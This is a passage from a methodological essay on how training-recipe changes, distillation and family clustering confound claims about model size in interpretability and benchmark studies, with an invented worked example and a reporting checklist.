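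$$y = a_f + g(s) + \gamma r + \text{noise}.$$

Here $y$ is the measured property, $a_f$ is a starting level for family $f$, and $g(s)$ is the effect of size $s$. The recipe $r$ is 0 for the old recipe and 1 for the new one, and $\gamma$ is the effect of switching. If only the largest model has the new recipe, the expected difference between it and the next model down is

$$y_{\text{large}} - y_{\text{medium}} = \big[g(s_{\text{large}}) - g(s_{\text{medium}})\big] + \gamma.$$

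Measurements within the family reveal only this sum, not how much of it comes from size.

### An invented example with two families

All the numbers in this example are invented. The Alder family has 2B and 8B models, which its developer distilled, and a 32B model, which the developer trained from scratch. A probe scores 40 on the 2B model, 50 on the 8B and 75 on the 32B.

| | 2B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
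| Measured score | 40 | 50 | 75 |
| Effect of size alone, if the recipe doesn't matter | 40 | 50 | 75 |
| Effect of size alone, if training from scratch adds 15 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

Both explanations fit the data perfectly. Either scale matters more as models grow, or every fourfold increase in size adds 10 points and the rest of the jump comes from the change in training recipe.

Now add the Birch family, whose developer distilled only the 2B model.

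| | 2B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 (distilled) | 50 (distilled) | 75 (from scratch) |
| Birch | 30 (distilled) | 55 (from scratch) | 65 (from scratch) |

Alder leads by 10 points at 2B, where both models are distilled, and by 10 again at 32B, where neither is. At 8B, only Birch's model was trained from scratch, and it leads by 5 points instead of trailing by 10. Training from scratch seems to add 15 points at 8B. Explaining the scores by size alone would mean accepting that going from 2B to 8B adds 10 points in Alder and 25 in Birch.

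The second family is less informative about the 32B models, because neither family has a distilled model of that size. If training from scratch also adds 15 points at 32B, size accounts for 10 points of the 25-point difference at the top of Alder, but if it adds nothing at 32B, size accounts for all 25. The scores in the table fit both cases. Attributing only 10 points to size therefore assumes that the recipe has the same effect at both sizes. In Lu and Liu's experiments, the same 8B teacher helped a 1.7B student much more than an 8B one, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

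The example also assumes that size has the same effect in both families, even if they start at different levels. *Sloth* (2024), a method for predicting benchmark scores, similarly assumes that families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computation into skill. This kind of assumption seems to work fairly well for scores. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), a simple baseline with a separate starting level for each family predicted slightly better than the paper's own method. The assumption is riskier for internal measures, since the error of Wu and Wei's probes fell much faster with size in Qwen3.5 than in Ministral-3.

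### Comparing sizes on the same side of a break

The most direct remedy is to leave out the sizes where the recipe changes. *Saying, Not Knowing* compares how well smaller and larger models from six families still understand rare words after compression, and the larger ones generally hold up better. Its Gemma 2 pair (2B and 9B) and its Llama 3.2 pair (1B and 3B) each stay on one side of a recipe change, so a switch to training from scratch can't explain those two results. This approach limits the comparison to a narrow range of sizes, and the token budget may still differ between them.

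Many studies skip this step. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) groups its models by family and size and treats architecture, tokenizer and pretraining mixture as fixed within a family. That assumption is usually safe for the tokenizer, but in Qwen3 and OLMo 2, whether it holds for the architecture depends on which sizes a study compares.

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it compares models' activations with brain activity during a creativity task. The correlation between model size and the closeness of the match was 0.90 across five Gemma 3 models and 0.89 across six Qwen2.5 models.

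A correlation that high can come from a single break. Suppose a property jumps between Gemma 3's 1B and 4B models, where Google added image input and longer context, and is otherwise constant. Its correlation with the logarithm of size would be about 0.90. A single jump between Qwen2.5's 3B and 7B models, where the input and output embeddings become separate, would give 0.86. The brain match in Gemma 3 rose at every step, so a single jump can't fully explain it, but readers can't tell that from the correlation alone. Researchers should report both the overall correlation and the trend on each side of a break.

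### Repeating the comparison in other families

A second family helps most if its recipe changes at a different size, but these changes often fall at similar sizes. Gemma 3 changes between 1B and 4B, Qwen2.5 between 3B and 7B, Qwen3 between 4B and 8B, and Llama 3 between 3B and 8B. A property that seems to emerge at around 7B in several families could therefore be partly due to a different recipe change in each. The direction that Aamir and Bin Adil linked to giving up correct answers passed their test only above the recipe change in both Qwen2.5 and Llama, although they discounted the Llama sizes because of their shared lineage.

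Adding models can also make a trend disappear. Vicidomini found that after the layer where truth is easiest to read, feed-forward layers tend to work against the truth direction while attention supports it. This opposition seemed to depend on scale in four models, but it no longer tracked parameter count when the sample grew to ten. Vicidomini now considers the sample too small to decide either way.

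### Pairs matched in size

If two models have the same size and differ in only one attribute, the difference between them estimates the effect of that attribute. TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-1B are fairly close to such a pair, though their training text differs too. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses a matched pair of 3B models, along with Pythia, for its main tests. Within Qwen2.5, the paper's internal measure stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 over a 64-fold range of sizes, with no consistent trend.

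Base and post-trained versions of the same model are the easiest pairs to find, but an estimate from one pair may not apply to another. In Vicidomini's maps of how models arrange different kinds of truth, Qwen2.5-3B and its instruction-tuned version agreed almost perfectly, at 0.983, while Gemma 2 2B and its instruction-tuned version agreed at 0.882. A correction for instruction tuning based on the Qwen pair would be much too small for Gemma, whose instruction-tuned version also matched the other models less well than any other in the study.

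Comparing models of about the same size can also show when a trend across sizes is too small to trust. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured, roughly speaking, how tree-like the arrangement of activations is. Typical values ranged from 0.429 to 0.633 among models of about the same size, while the changes with size within families were −0.029 and +0.035. A modest difference in recipe between sizes could easily produce a change of 0.03.

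### Counting related models as one cluster

Models from one family aren't independent observations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compared how GPT-2 and Pythia models complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. By its measure, agreement averaged 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. Testing another Pythia size therefore adds much less evidence about language models in general than testing another family.

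For an average over $n$ models in families of $m$, a standard formula gives the number of independent models that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation that lies between families. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* puts that share at 56.8% for its measure, though three families with a single model each inflate the figure. At that value, 12 models in three families of four are worth about 4.4 independent ones.

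Clustering by family makes the stated uncertainty more accurate, but it doesn't remove a confound. If every family switches recipe at its largest size, the estimated effect of size will still be wrong. Clustering is also unreliable with only two or three families.

Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) notes that giving each language family its own starting level ignores the branches within it, and treats a family that split 700 to 800 years ago like one that split more than 10,000 years ago. Llama 3.2 3B and its parent, Llama 3.1 8B, are more closely related than two sizes of Qwen2.5 are. A researcher who knows the lineage can group models by descent instead of brand name, which would also place DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with their Qwen and Llama parents.

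### Adjusting for general ability

Larger models are usually better at most tasks, so a researcher may want to know whether a mechanism changes with size beyond what general ability predicts. Size is a poor substitute for ability across families. In the experiments behind *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, a Qwen model with 4.7 billion parameters outscored a mixture-of-experts model with 35.5 billion, about three billion of them active. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* therefore measures ability with MMLU scores alongside size, and leaves Pythia out of that analysis because it lacks those scores.

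Adjusting for an ability baseline removes part of the effect of size if larger models are more able and their greater ability brings a new mechanism with it. Results with and without the adjustment are therefore both worth reporting. The measure of ability can also be distorted, because some models have been trained on the test format and others haven't.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined this problem in 56 base models from 70M to 70B parameters. With the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than earlier models on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers suspected that newer models had seen more text resembling the tests, such as multiple-choice questions, though not necessarily the test questions themselves.

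They fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gaps between old and new models shrank to about half a point. To check the explanation, they fine-tuned only some of the older models in this way, which recreated gaps of 9 and 22 points. Then fine-tuning all the models once more removed those gaps.

Equal practice also changed the apparent effect of scale. Before practice, the older models scored near chance on MMLU until they reached roughly the training computation of Pythia-6.9B. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to score above chance at about the training computation of Pythia-410M. Smaller models had seemed to lack the ability partly because they were unfamiliar with the format. The logarithm of training computation explained 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% after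 it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that the correction assumes models are fine-tuned enough that extra practice no longer matters. The close match between old and new models supports this assumption. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), a reinforcement learning method that needs no supervised training set also made model rankings on related benchmarks more similar.

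Equal fine-tuning only partly corrects comparisons of mechanisms, because it can change or create the circuit being studied. It suits questions about what models of different sizes can learn from the same training, but it can hide what they learned in pretraining. It also can't equalize the number of layers or key-value heads. A researcher could measure a mechanism before and after fine-tuning. If a trend across sizes disappears afterward, it may have come from unequal exposure in pretraining, but the fine-tuning might also have created the mechanism in the small models for the first time.

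Changing the prompt is a safer adjustment. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored the probability each model assigned to each answer, without listing the options in the prompt. When the prompt listed the options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. A circuit study can similarly use plain text continuations that don't require practice with a special format.

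### How much design and data add to size

Liu and colleagues adjusted for many differences at once across 92 base models, which ranged from 11M to 110B parameters. They used decision trees to predict the benchmark scores of held-out models, first from parameter and token counts alone and then with details of architecture and data added. The table gives the average error in percentage points, starting with a baseline that always predicts the median score.

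| | Median score | Size and tokens | Size, tokens, design and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Details about design and data improved predictions most on LAMBADA, while size and tokens accounted for most of the predictive power on MMLU and GSM8K. The most useful of these details were mostly about data, especially the share of code. After a correction for publication bias, GQA was associated with scores about 3 points higher, with wide uncertainty. Newer models are more likely to use GQA and also differ in other ways, so this estimate doesn't isolate GQA's effect.

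If models from one family appeared in both the fitting and the test data, design details might have improved the predictions partly by identifying the family. The researchers checked two findings about data by training 460M-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each. The results mostly matched the predictions, but between two of the data mixtures, one measure of truthfulness changed in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

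The same approach could work for linear probes, which a researcher can run on dozens of models, but it is much harder for circuits that take weeks to map. The estimates themselves don't transfer, because a design choice that barely affects a benchmark may greatly affect an internal measure, as GQA does with ablation counts.

### Training small matched models

A controlled experiment can estimate the effect of one difference directly, such as $\gamma$ in the invented example. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reduces the compute this takes by running ten experiments in one training run. It retrained OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens with ten planned changes and used the original model as a baseline. It also trained versions with 179M, 546M and 2.7B parameters, so a researcher can check whether an effect depends on size. This method works for changes to the data that don't interfere with one another,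 but comparing two architectures still requires a separate training run for each.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) warns that real differences between carefully tuned architectures can almost disappear in a training run as small as 1.3B parameters and 100 billion tokens. A null result at that scale is therefore weak evidence that a design choice is harmless at 70B.

Researchers also disagree about what a fair comparison between designs requires. *Physics of Language Models* tunes the training settings for each model, while Bertsch and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for every model in OlmPool. Shared settings may favor some designs over others. Separate tuning avoids that, but then the models differ in their settings as well as their architecture. Testing the main result both ways is worthwhile if the budget allows.

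### What a claim about a mechanism can generalize over

Even a fair comparison needs a clear idea of what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and proposes five ways mechanisms in two instances might correspond. The last column of the table applies these five ways to uneven families.

| Correspondence | Example of a claim | Main risk in an uneven family |
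|---|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that copy a name | One ablation may remove more in one model |
| Position | The heads sit halfway through the network | Depth may not rise with size, and pruning can preserve position |
| Development | The heads appear after 2 billion tokens | Companies rarely release checkpoints |
| Relations | One head uses what another head wrote | Shared keys or parallel layers change the possible connections |
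| Configuration | Activations or weights form the same pattern | A parent or teacher may have passed the pattern on |

Trott regards function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other four as further evidence. Circuits can match on only some of the five. Pythia's previous-token heads, for example, formed at similar times but often in different layers. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. A claim about when these heads form can therefore generalize across Pythia's seeds and sizes even if a claim about their layer can't.

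Trott's definition allows additional attributes, and commercial families need at least one to cover distillation. Pruning fits under initial parameters, since the small model starts from its parent's weights. Distillation doesn't fit as easily, because two models can share an architecture, starting weights and training text and still differ if only one was trained with a teacher.

A claim should state both the kind of correspondence and the range of models behind it. For example, evidence from Gemma 2 could support the claim that "heads with this function occur in distilled models from 2B to 9B", but not that "this mechanism is universal".

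### When a commercial family is good enough

The best reason to study commercial families is that people use them. When a researcher wants to know whether a safety probe works on every model a company sells, the differences between sizes are part of the test. A trend within the family may also help predict how the probe will do on the next release, as long as the recipe doesn't change again. Neither use justifies attributing the trend to parameter count.

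A finding that holds across models trained with different recipes can also be more robust than one from a controlled suite. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found similar phases of behavior during training in 1,418 model checkpoints, including some from models that aren't transformers, so the phases probably don't depend on one design.

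The argument works best for claims that something stays the same across sizes, because differences in training recipe would usually make the results differ. It is weaker if the models share a parent or teacher. It doesn't support a claim that something grows with size, because the differences in recipe may also cause an increase.

Large effects can outweigh confounds, but only if someone has measured how large the confounds are. Suppose matched experiments showed that training from scratch adds at most 5 points at any size in the Alder family. At least 20 of the 25 points at the top would then need another explanation, and scale would be a strong candidate. Without such a limit, a 25-point jump is no better evidence for scale than a 5-point one, since the recipe could explain all of it. The limit must also hold for large models, and the experiments must account for design choices that have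 a bigger effect together than separately.

### What to report for each size

Readers can judge these arguments only if a study describes every model it compares. Even a basic quantity like training computation may need explaining. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists it for Gemma 2 2B both with and without the teacher model's share, and the figures differ greatly. If a company hasn't disclosed a detail about one model, the study should report it as undisclosed instead of assuming that it matches the other sizes.

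| | Report for each size |
|---|---|
| Size | Total parameters, parameters outside the embeddings, and active parameters if they differ |
| Architecture | Layers, width, query and key-value heads, head size, tied or separate embeddings |
| Pretraining | Objective, token budget, data mixture, longest training sequences |
| Lineage | Parent and teacher, and whether either is also in the comparison |
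| Post-training | Base or post-trained, and the method used at that size |
| Measurement | Numerical precision, software version, prompt format, and what one ablation removes |
| Variation | Number of seeds or repeated searches, and how much the results differed |
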